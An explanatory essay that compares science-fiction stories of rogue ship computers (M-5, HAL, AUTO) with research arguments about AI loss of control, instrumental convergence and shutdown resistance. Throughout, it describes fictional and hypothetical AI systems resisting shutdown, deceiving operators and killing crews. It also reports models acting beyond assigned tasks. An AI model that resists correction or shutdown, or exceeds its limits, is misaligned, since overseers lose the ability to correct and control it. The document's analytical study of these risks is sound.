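# Loss of control to AI in science fiction and in serious arguments about catastrophic risk

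## The starship scenario and the claim it is compared with

The starship scenario is a plot pattern in science fiction in which the crew of a spacecraft removes its commander to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) that runs the ship or is taking it over. In outline, the machine controls navigation, doors and air, and an officer notices that it has begun to act against the people on board. The commander, who trusts the machine or needs it for the mission, refuses to switch it off, so the crew takes command and does so. The pattern is a composite of several works. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for instance, has the murderous computer and the disconnection but no mutiny, while other works supply the quarrel over command.

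Researchers who warn about advanced AI argue that people could permanently lose control of AI systems, and that the consequences could extend to human extinction. This claim was again in public dispute in September 2026. Veiga reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. People who hear such a warning often think of a film. Whether the film helps them assess the warning depends on how much of its plot would also have to be true in the real world for the warning to be correct.

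### What the claim says

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives a consensus statement of the claim. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems acting beyond the control of any person or institution, with "no clear path to regaining control". General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, whereas a chess program does one. The second condition is the more important one because it excludes failures that people can readily correct. A chatbot that threatens its user is behaving as nobody intended, but its developer can withdraw or retrain it. The report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

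In this literature, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email, with little or no human oversight. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intend. It requires no malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "go to the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's performance which one it had learned.

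The same report's glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, including extinction. Because severity counts as well as probability, some experts think loss of control deserves attention even though its likelihood is very uncertain.

Losing control in this way would require three conditions. A system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers. It would also need a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody directs it to or because it is misaligned. Finally, people would have to deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to critical infrastructure and permission to execute code or move money. Consciousness is not required,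 since Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

The starship scenario assumes from the outset that the computer is clever, that it has turned on the crew, and that someone has already wired it to the air supply. For actual systems, these assumptions are most of what experts dispute. Some think extinction is a plausible outcome. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of their day lacked the capabilities to pose such risks but were improving in relevant areas. Veiga notes that in July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had given them.

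Whether an incident of that kind counts as loss of control depends partly on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared existing definitions and found no agreed one. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which might cover an ordinary malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase about having no clear path back, but explicitly includes cases in which people passively cede control without any conflict.

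Stix and colleagues responded by grading scenarios on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded loss of control" is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. On these scales the starship scenario is mild, because it endangers only the people aboard one ship and they regain control of it. By the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, the crew never quite lost control, because they had a path to regaining it.

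### The seven assumptions

For the plot to work as told, seven things must hold:

1. The machine pursues an aim that its operators do not share.
2. It acts to prevent people from stopping it.
3. People nearby see the danger in time.
4. One commander's authority keeps it running.
5. Removing the commander restores the power to switch it off.
6. There is one machine in one place, and no rival runs another.
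7. The people left in charge can manage without it, and are willing to.

The danger in the scenario is a machine that has its own aim and resists interruption. Everything else on the list is part of the rescue. A critic can therefore show that the plot is wildly implausible without showing that anybody is safe. The plot would fail if nobody noticed in time, if copies of the system were running in forty data centres, or if the crew could not keep the air circulating without the computer, because the heroes would then lose. The researchers' claim does not depend on a rescue, and some versions of it do not depend on the machine resisting interruption either.

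The number of assumptions also matters. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all seven hold would be 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 per cent. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because four in five is an invented figure and the assumptions are not independent (a machine that can conceal its aim also makes timely discovery less likely). Each added detail makes a story more vivid, and so more persuasive, even though it makes the plot less probable.

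### What a story can show, and what it cannot

A story can show that a chain of events is coherent, meaning that one step could lead to the next without anyone behaving absurdly. It can also raise a question that people have overlooked. An engineer designing an off switch may think hard about the wiring and never ask who has the authority to press it when the person in charge objects. That question is central to the starship scenario. Even as a test of coherence, though, a story is weak, because the author decides whether the switch works.

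No story can establish how likely the chain is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), mainly on the grounds that stories do not use probability distributions. He illustrates the point with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Nobody could read a novel written like that, so the author has to choose one course of events and fill in the details, even if the characters do not know what comes next.

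Fiction authors also don't choose their scenarios at random. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Bostrom thinks such an ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes repel an invasion of monsters or robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. In the starship scenario, the crew sees the danger in time because the story could not continue otherwise, so the third assumption on the list is an especially poor one to learn from fiction.

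The essay also describes the problem in terms of information. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Yudkowsky treats the proposition that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit one, so it starts at odds of about one to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, and a handful more bits would make the proposition nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility worth discussing, and someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step without realising it.

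Yudkowsky argues in the essay that people treat films as historical cases, even though few viewers believe they have seen the future. When someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", another person replies that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened. Yudkowsky admits to having made the same mistake. In an argument over whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying that the man had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional. He allows that the way Vinge wrote the character may be some evidence of what Vinge expected. That seems right, and it makes a careful author's scenario modest evidence, worth about as much as the author's judgement as a forecaster.

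The argument is compatible with using imagined futures as a tool. The *International AI Safety Report* presents four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A reader who sees four scenarios side by side is less likely to mistake any one of them for a prediction than a viewer who sees the single scenario in a film.

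The opposite error is to dismiss a claim because a film contains it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a paper for policymakers from a think tank called the Sapience Project, found that critics of AI risk often attacked the plots of films instead of researchers' hypotheses. Some attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to distance themselves from them. According to Eden, nearly all the careful versions of the argument reject the robot uprising and instead describe a system that harms people because their welfare plays no part in its aim. Eden was writing to defend the legitimacy of the debate, and "nearly all" is one advocate's reading of a large literature. Even if that reading is wrong, a film is not evidence for or against a hypothesis, however silly its plot. The worry is also older than the films people use to mock it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good,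 all founding figures in computing, had raised it well before *The Terminator* was released in 1984.

Eden also grants that some science fiction has greatly helped people understand how AI might behave, and singles out *2001* and *Ex Machina* for machines that are subtler and more rational than those in the usual uprising story. So the seven assumptions are worth testing against evidence from outside the stories. Theory can show whether resistance to shutdown would follow from ordinary aims. Experiments can show what particular models do under set conditions, and the incidents of 2026 can show what agents have done outside the limits people set for them. Cases where people tried to halt AI work can show who had the power to stop it in those cases, and studies of readers and trained models can show how the stories affect both.

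None of this establishes a probability of catastrophe, and the experiments support less than their headlines suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rates each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced findings that would carry over to real use. It grades the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and the systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

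Better experiments may not fully close that gap. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. For example, finding out for certain whether a system would escape would require giving it a real chance to do so.

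## What the stories say

Most elements of the starship scenario appear in five screen works: two episodes of the television series *Star Trek*, the paired films *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *2010*, the animated film *WALL-E*, and a two-part story from the series *Battlestar Galactica*. Only one of them shows a crew deposing its commander for siding with machines, and its writers put the crew in the wrong.

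### A captain who cannot switch the machine off

"The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode broadcast in March 1968, has the most fully worked-out struggle between a crew and its ship's computer. Starfleet, the service that operates the starship Enterprise, orders Captain Kirk to test the M-5, a computer that can run an entire ship. Commodore Wesley delivers the order and tells Kirk that he need only sit back. Twenty of the crew stay aboard. Kirk therefore loses his command to the machine at the beginning of the story, on the lawful order of his superiors.

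The early warnings all have innocent explanations. The M-5 picks a landing party and leaves out Kirk and the ship's doctor, McCoy, as non-essential. It cuts the power to several decks while drawing more for itself, and its inventor, Dr Daystrom, says nobody was using those decks. In a mock battle against two other Starfleet ships, it reacts faster than any human crew could, and wins. Wesley sends his compliments to the M-5 and his regards to "Captain Dunsel", using cadets' slang for a part that serves no purpose. Kirk distrusts the computer, but he also suspects himself of clinging to his job, so he does not know how far to trust his own unease.

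The danger becomes plain when the M-5 changes course to destroy the Woden, an ore freighter with nobody on board. Kirk orders the computer disengaged. In *The Ultimate Computer*, a recap for the science fiction website Reactor, the novelist Keith DeCandido describes the crew's attempts. The bridge controls have no effect. In engineering, the crew finds that the M-5 has put a force field around itself. When Ensign Harper tries to disconnect it from its power supply, a beam kills him and links the computer directly to the engines. Spock, the science officer, and Scott, the engineer, then try to bypass the circuits that steer the ship, and they briefly think they have succeeded. According to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, the M-5 had moved its commands to new lines and was sending false signals down the old ones.

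Daystrom defends the M-5 throughout. He tells Kirk that Harper "merely got in the way" of a computer that needed a new power source (quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*), and he compares the machine to a child that is still learning. He also makes a serious argument that a computer able to explore space would spare the people who now die doing it. Eventually he reveals that he made the M-5 think by imprinting the patterns of his own memory on its circuits. Daystrom won the highest scientific prizes at 24 and has spent the two decades since trying to show that his success was no accident.

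Four Starfleet ships arrive for a second exercise. The M-5 mistakes it for a real battle and fires at full power, killing 53 people on the Lexington and everyone on the Excalibur. The M-5 also controls communications, so Wesley, aboard the Lexington, can only assume that Kirk ordered the attack. He gets permission to destroy the Enterprise.

After every technical remedy fails, the crew tries argument. Daystrom speaks to the M-5 first, but he drifts into a tirade about his career and Spock knocks him out. Kirk then asks the computer why it must survive. It answers that it will take over dangerous work so people can be safe. Kirk asks whether it may murder to survive, and it replies that murder is contrary to the laws of man and God. Kirk has it scan the Excalibur, where nobody is left alive. The M-5 concludes that it has committed murder, for which the penalty is death, and shuts itself down.

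Each step of this depends on a moral rule that the M-5 happens to hold, presumably because it inherited Daystrom's. A computer whose only goal was survival would have had no reason to accept the verdict. The shutdown also leaves the Enterprise adrift and unable to send a message, with three armed ships closing in, so the crew's survival depends on the enemy commander, Wesley, who is a friend of Kirk's. Kirk keeps the shields down, hoping that Wesley will not take this for a trap, and Wesley holds his fire. According to *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Myers and Atkinson, 2010), Kirk afterwards tells Spock that any other commander would have followed orders and destroyed them, but that he knew Wesley and gambled on his humanity.

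### A commander who wants to fight the machine

No crew removes its human commander in the M-5 story, but one does, for a different reason, in "The Doomsday Machine", which *Star Trek* had broadcast in October 1967. The machine is an automated weapon, miles long, that breaks up planets and consumes the rubble as fuel. Kirk guesses that a vanished civilisation built it as a bluff, a threat too terrible to carry out, and that it outlived the war, but nobody in the episode learns whether he is right. The weapon is heading for a densely populated group of colonies when the Enterprise finds a wrecked sister ship, the Constellation. The only person on board is its commander, Commodore Decker, who had sent his crew down to a planet for safety, only for the machine to destroy that planet.

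While Kirk is stranded on the wreck, Decker takes command of the Enterprise from Spock, as regulations allow the senior officer present to do. Spock wants to collect Kirk and warn the colonies, but Decker wants to attack at point-blank range, even though the ship's weapons can't penetrate the machine's hull.

The officers then argue over who may stop Decker. According to Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2009), McCoy is ready to certify Decker unfit, but Spock points out that the certificate would be invalid because McCoy has not examined him. A viewer's note on IMDb's *The Doomsday Machine* page objects that a chief medical officer can order an examination of anyone serving on the ship. Once the attack has failed and the weapon is pulling the Enterprise in, Spock has a stronger argument, that going on would be suicide and attempted suicide is grounds for relieving an officer of duty. Decker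 gives up the attack but keeps command. Then Kirk gets through by radio and orders Spock to relieve Decker on Kirk's personal authority as captain, which no regulation supports. Decker refuses to recognise the order and steps down only when Spock threatens to arrest him. Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) adds that two security guards on the bridge were quite ready to make the arrest.

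Removing Decker from command saves the ship from a hopeless attack but has no effect on the weapon, which never depended on him. Decker then escapes, steals a shuttlecraft and flies it into the machine's mouth, where the explosion slightly reduces its power. The deposed officer's attack gives Kirk the idea of sending in the Constellation, rigged to explode, and this stops the machine.

### Machines that follow somebody else's orders

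In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a ship bound for Jupiter. Two men, Bowman and Poole, are awake, and three colleagues are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the antenna controls is about to fail. The men bring the part in and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth also concludes that HAL has made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if the error is confirmed, but it reads their lips through the window.

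HAL then kills Poole by cutting his air supply while he is outside the ship, and kills the three sleepers by switching off their life support. It refuses to let Bowman back in after he goes out to recover Poole's body. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out the modules that support HAL's higher functions, one at a time, while HAL pleads with him to stop. Command is never in dispute, because Bowman, who disconnects HAL, is the mission commander.

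Kubrick gives only a hint of HAL's reasons. After the disconnection, a recorded briefing plays, and Bowman learns that only HAL, among those awake on the ship, had known the purpose of the voyage. The explanation came sixteen years later in Peter Hyams's sequel, *2010* (1984). HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, discovers that officials in Washington had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. He had designed HAL to process information without distorting or concealing it, so HAL could not both obey the order and work as designed. HAL also had instructions to complete the mission alone if the crew died, so with them dead it could finish its task without having to deceive anyone.

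The ending of *2010* reverses that mistake. Another crew needs HAL to fire its ship's engines to help them escape from Jupiter, and the manoeuvre will leave HAL behind to be destroyed. Chandra at first hides this from HAL, but when he tells the truth, HAL cooperates.

*WALL-E* (2008), an animated film by Andrew Stanton, also centres on a secret order. For seven hundred years the liner Axiom has carried passengers away from an Earth buried in rubbish. When a probe brings back a living plant, the ship is supposed to go home, but AUTO, the autopilot, has an assistant robot steal the plant. When the captain demands a reason, AUTO plays him a recording. In it, the head of the company that owned the ship, convinced that the clean-up of Earth has failed, tells the autopilots to take control and never return. The captain replies that the plant proves the order is out of date. AUTO considers this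 irrelevant and confines him to his quarters. The captain, who like his passengers has spent his life in a floating chair, stands up and switches the ship to manual control.

HAL and AUTO mutiny, but each has a better claim than the people on board to be following orders. In both films, the machine's aim comes from people far away who told it something they kept from those on board. The first of the seven assumptions, that the machine pursues an aim its operators do not share, is therefore true of the crew but not of the people who wrote the instructions.

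### A mutiny that the writers condemn

In *Battlestar Galactica*, humans built machines called Cylons, which later destroyed nearly all of humanity. Fewer than 40,000 survivors travel in a fleet under Admiral Adama. By the last-season episodes broadcast in early 2009, a faction of Cylons has broken with the rest and allied itself with the humans. The fleet's leaders announce that they will fit its ships with Cylon technology, which would triple the range of their faster-than-light drives.

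Felix Gaeta, an officer whom Cylons have betrayed several times, finds this intolerable. In "The Oath" he frees the jailed politician Tom Zarek, and they start a mutiny. Armed crew members seize the Galactica and arrest Adama. In "Blood on the Scales" Zarek puts Adama on trial, acts as judge and sentences him to death by firing squad. He also has the members of the Quorum, the civilian legislature, shot, which appals Gaeta. Loyal officers free Adama and retake the ship, and Gaeta and Zarek die by firing squad.

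On paper, the mutineers have a stronger case than most fictional crews. The machines have a record of mass murder, the commander trusts them, and he is about to give them a part in how every ship moves. The episodes discredit the people who act on Gaeta's fear more than they refute the fear itself. The allied Cylons do nothing treacherous during the revolt, and the massacre of the Quorum makes it clear that viewers should side against the mutineers. A mutineer could be right about the machines and still belong to a murderous faction, but the two episodes give viewers little chance to consider that.

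### The five plots side by side

| Work | What the machine wants | Who defends it | How the danger comes to light | Who loses command, and by what authority | What ends the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Ultimate Computer" | To survive, so that it can replace people in dangerous work | Daystrom, its inventor | It destroys a freighter | Kirk, to the computer, by order of Starfleet | Kirk persuades it that it is guilty of murder |
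| "The Doomsday Machine" | Apparently, planets to use as fuel | Nobody | Ruined star systems and a wrecked ship's log | Spock, by Decker's rank; then Decker, by Kirk's personal order and a threat of arrest | An explosion inside the machine |
| *2001* and *2010* | To complete a secret mission | Chandra, its creator, in the sequel | It reports a fault that nobody else can find | Nobody | Bowman disconnects it; later, Chandra tells it the truth |
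| *WALL-E* | To keep the ship away from Earth | Nobody living; a company head gave the order | The captain asks why the plant has gone | The captain, to the autopilot, under the secret order | The captain switches to manual control |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | An alliance with the humans | Adama and the civilian president | Gaeta infers it from past betrayals | Adama, by force, with a trial afterwards | The alliance proves no threat here; loyal officers end the mutiny |

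The next table compares the same works on the seven assumptions. "Makes" means that the plot relies on the assumption, and "denies" means that events in the plot contradict it.

| Assumption | "The Ultimate Computer" | "The Doomsday Machine" | *2001* and *2010* | *WALL-E* | *Battlestar Galactica* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine has an aim its operators do not share | Makes | Leaves open | Makes | Makes | Denies |
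| 2. It acts to prevent people from stopping it | Makes | Makes | Makes | Makes | Leaves open |
| 3. People nearby see the danger in time | Denies | Makes | Denies | Makes | Denies |
| 4. One commander's authority keeps it running | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies | Makes |
| 5. Removing the commander restores the off switch | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| 6. There is one machine in one place, with no rival | Makes | Makes | Makes | Makes | Denies |
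| 7. People can manage without it, and are willing to | Makes | Leaves open | Makes | Makes | Leaves open |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. Kirk's crew, for example, recognises the danger before the second war game, but the M-5 has already protected itself by then, and hundreds of people die, so "in time" seems too generous. In "The Doomsday Machine" the warning comes too late for Decker's crew but early enough for the colonies. The captain of the Axiom manages without the autopilot, but his passengers cannot walk, so the ship is doubtful evidence that people can manage without one.

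The two rows about command are less ambiguous. Only in *Battlestar Galactica* does a commander's authority sustain the arrangement with the machines, and there the writers side with the commander. No work shows a crew regaining the power to switch a machine off by removing the person in charge, so the part of the starship scenario that sounds most like a plan of action has the least support even in the fiction. Kirk, Bowman and the captain of the Axiom all want their machines stopped, and each has undisputed authority over his human crew, but they lack a working switch or physical access to it.

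In four of the five works, there is only one machine to deal with, and it resists. Spock does wonder at the end of "The Doomsday Machine" whether more such weapons are drifting about, and Kirk says he hopes not.

### Uprising as one fear among four

These plots belong to a wider group of stories. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, summarises a 2019 article in which Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted English-language Western stories about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of immortality through better medicine is paired with the fear of inhumanity, in which people extend their lives until they are more machine than human. Ease, or freedom from drudgery, is paired with obsolescence. Gratification, in which machines satisfy every desire, is paired with alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. Dominance, or power over others through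 better means of defence, is paired with uprising, in which that power turns on the people who built it.

The pairing helps explain the M-5. Starfleet tests it in war games because a ship that reacts faster than its enemies would be valuable, and the same speed that wins the first exercise makes the second a slaughter. The planet-destroying weapon fits even better if Kirk is right about its origin. HAL fits badly because nobody built it to dominate anyone.

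Most of the works mix several fears. The first half of "The Ultimate Computer" is about obsolescence, and the episode turns to uprising only when the computer destroys a freighter. In *WALL-E*, seven centuries of ease and gratification have left the passengers helpless, and AUTO's revolt is almost a side effect of that helplessness.

The four pairs classify stories by subject and don't measure how often machines rebel in them or how often the rebels win. Cave and colleagues' survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom gives a rough indication of how widely each idea circulates. Of those asked, 44 per cent had come across the uprising narrative in the media or in conversation, compared with 55 per cent for obsolescence and 53 per cent for ease. However, the survey described uprising mildly, as the possibility that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people, and someone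 could have heard of that without seeing a story in which a machine revolts.

### What drama selects for

A writer with fifty minutes to fill needs a danger the audience can see. The M-5's first suspicious act is to draw extra power from empty decks. An engineer might find that more worrying than anything else in the first half of the episode, but it appears only as an entry on a readout, and Daystrom explains it away in a sentence, which he could not do with the exploding freighter. If a computer passed every test and went wrong where nobody was looking, the actors would have nothing to react to. Even in this episode, Myers and Atkinson complain, Chekov, the navigator, has little to do during the battles except flinch and grimace.

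Drama also favours a named culprit, such as Daystrom, whom McCoy can send for treatment by the end. Starfleet built its exercise around a computer that, as McCoy remarks, has no off switch, but no character asks who approved that. Myers wonders why Wesley is so keen on a machine that would presumably replace him too, and finds no answer in the script. Like Daystrom, the officials who told HAL to lie, the company head in *WALL-E* and Zarek in *Battlestar Galactica* give the audience someone to blame for what might otherwise look like an organisation's failure.

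Once the machine is out of control, somebody has to do something decisive. Atkinson asks why nobody thought of talking to the M-5 before it attacked the Starfleet ships. In a real emergency, talking would be sensible to try early because it takes almost no effort. In a script, it has to come last, because if it worked in the twentieth minute there would be no war game. The need for decisive action is also why Bowman must crawl through HAL's memory with a tool in his hand, and why the captain of the Axiom must stand up.

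The drafts of the two *Star Trek* episodes show some of this selection. The mathematician Laurence Wolfe wrote the original story of "The Ultimate Computer" about Daystrom and his machine, and hardly used the ship's crew. D. C. Fontana, who rewrote it, added Kirk's fear that a computer would replace him. This gave the hero something to lose, and it also moved the subject from the computer's behaviour to the captain's feelings. In Norman Spinrad's first draft of "The Doomsday Machine", as Reactor recounts, Decker lives and admits his mistakes. That ending may be more instructive, but it is a much weaker climax than the broadcast version, in which Decker dies in the attempt that shows Kirk how to win.

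Some constraints come from budgets and the weekly format rather than from ideas. Spinrad wrote "The Doomsday Machine" to use sets that the studio already had, which saved money. A danger confined to one or two ships is cheaper to film than one spread across forty installations. *Star Trek* also had to bring back its ship and captain the following week, so the M-5 could not have won, whatever its capabilities.

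Isaac Asimov's rules of conduct for robots are an older example of a fictional device that readers have mistaken for a practical design. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls them a storytelling device and notes with some alarm that a 100-page report by the US Navy referred to them. Asimov's plots depended on the rules failing in interesting ways.

For these reasons, agreement among the five works is poor evidence about machines. Four of them put the danger in a single place, but these are not independent observations, because the writers may have worked under similar pressures and some had certainly seen the earlier works. Close reading can establish where a plot relies on luck and what its characters never try, but not whether a computer built by real engineers would hide its commands as the M-5 does or be open to Kirk's argument.

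The choice of works further limits the reading. All five are English-language productions about ships or fleets in space, chosen because they contain either a dangerous machine or a fight over command. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Western fiction, where aggressive figures like the Terminator predominate, with Japanese fiction, where an intelligent machine is more often a friend, like the robot cat Doraemon, or a tool. A table of five Japanese works might have had very little in the rows about resistance.

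Such stories can also be about something other than AI. Fontana meant Kirk's anxiety as a comment on people losing their jobs to machines in the late 1960s, and "The Doomsday Machine" twice compares its weapon to the hydrogen bomb. Dihal goes further in a book chapter quoted in a review in Reviews in History, arguing that the AI uprising narrative "is not about the technology itself" and instead echoes much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools. On that reading, the Cylons' rebellion against the humans who made them is a story about slavery, and its author would not have needed to know how a computer works.

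## Why a capable system might resist being stopped

Some of the scientists who first warned that machines might escape human control cited fiction. In a lecture in about 1951, Alan Turing said to expect machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's Erewhonians have destroyed most of their machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving much faster than people and would eventually become people's masters. In a 1951 radio talk, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote in *The Off-Switch Game*, Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that people should still feel greatly humbled.

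In a 1960 article for *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, discussed tales of granted wishes. In one, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The wish is fulfilled literally, without regard for anything he took for granted. Wiener thought a fast machine could be dangerous in the same way, because it might finish the job before its operators realised they had asked for the wrong thing.

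I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war and later advised Kubrick on *2001*, wrote in 1965 about a machine that could surpass people at every intellectual task. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and suggested that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

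All three used stories to point to a problem that engineers had neglected, not as evidence that the stories' events would happen. Wiener's tale illustrates the first of the seven assumptions, that the machine pursues an aim its operators do not share. The second, that the machine acts to prevent people from stopping it, needs a separate argument because the monkey's paw doesn't resist anyone.

### Aims that nobody intended

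Developers usually train AI systems by rewarding them, and the reward is often only a stand-in for what the developers care about. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI is likely to overpower humanity, but he accepts that the two sometimes differ. In one example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, researchers rewarded a system for the height of the top of a red toy brick, hoping that it would stack the red brick on a blue one. The system stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

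A system can also learn the wrong aim from a good reward, like the agent that went to the coin's old position. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad objects that a small misalignment need not be dangerous. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He argues that misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if a system cared far too little about people losing control of their future, or cared so much about something else that this outweighed the loss. The examples involving tomatoes and toy bricks do not show that developers will build such a system.

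Thorstad also thinks the best-known examples assume an implausibly stupid machine. In one, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he concedes was far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that single aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting everybody. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

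This is good evidence that a modern language model can recognise an instruction that nobody would want carried out literally, which Wiener's magic could not. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent working over hundreds of steps, with tools and a deadline. Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so even a system that understood what people meant might pursue something else, as a fraudster does.

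However, the thesis is only about what is possible. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to end up with the aim of doing that task than with any of the countless other aims it could have had. The first assumption is safe in its modest form, since systems do acquire aims that their makers did not intend. Theory alone cannot settle how far the aims of much more capable future systems will depart from what people want.

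### Staying on as a means to an end

The usual argument for the second assumption comes from Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Bostrom developed four years later. It depends on the idea of an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps with almost any final goal. Drivers have many different destinations, as the website If Anyone Builds It remarks in its page *Instrumental Convergence*, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. The argument has four steps:

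1. A system has an aim and chooses its actions by how well they serve that aim.
2. Once people have switched it off, it can do nothing more for the aim.
3. For almost any aim, then, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
4. If it can stop people from switching it off, and doing so costs little, the plan that best serves its aim will include stopping them.

Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to other things useful for many purposes, such as money, computing power and protection against anyone who might change the system's aim. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. It might turn the whole planet, including everyone living there, into computers to help with the proof.

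None of the four steps involves fear, hatred or consciousness. The system would only need to make plans in which its existence is useful, even if it did not value that existence in itself. HAL fits this fairly well, because it has a mission and the crew is about to disconnect it. The argument does not depend on its pleading with Bowman, though the pleading adds a great deal to the film. The M-5's reason for surviving is also instrumental, since it has to keep running to take over dangerous work from people.

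The argument depends mostly on its first and last steps, and most objections dispute one of them. A system that follows habits learned in training, without comparing plans, might never conclude that it should resist. Even a system that compares plans might find that the drawbacks of resisting outweigh the benefits, or that resisting conflicts with something else it values.

### Whether resistance needs an instinct

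Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this worry altogether in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans happen to have both. Our ancestors evolved the drive because those who fought for survival and status left more descendants. In their view, there is no reason to expect it in a machine that has never had to compete for survival.

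In an online discussion of the essay, Russell returned to the coffee example. Suppose that a robot's only reward is for fetching coffee, that a person nearby might switch it off, and that the robot can prevent this. To use invented numbers, if delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off first, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 on average. Preventing the interruption is worth 1, if doing so carries no penalty. The robot therefore does better by interfering, for a reason that does not depend on evolution.

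LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He added that designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended aim without safeguards, and that they could add more safeguards if it misbehaved. These points are reasonable, but they concern how people will design the machine and don't dispute Russell's arithmetic. Adding safeguards later also assumes that people will still be able to alter the machine, which a machine that resists correction would try to prevent.

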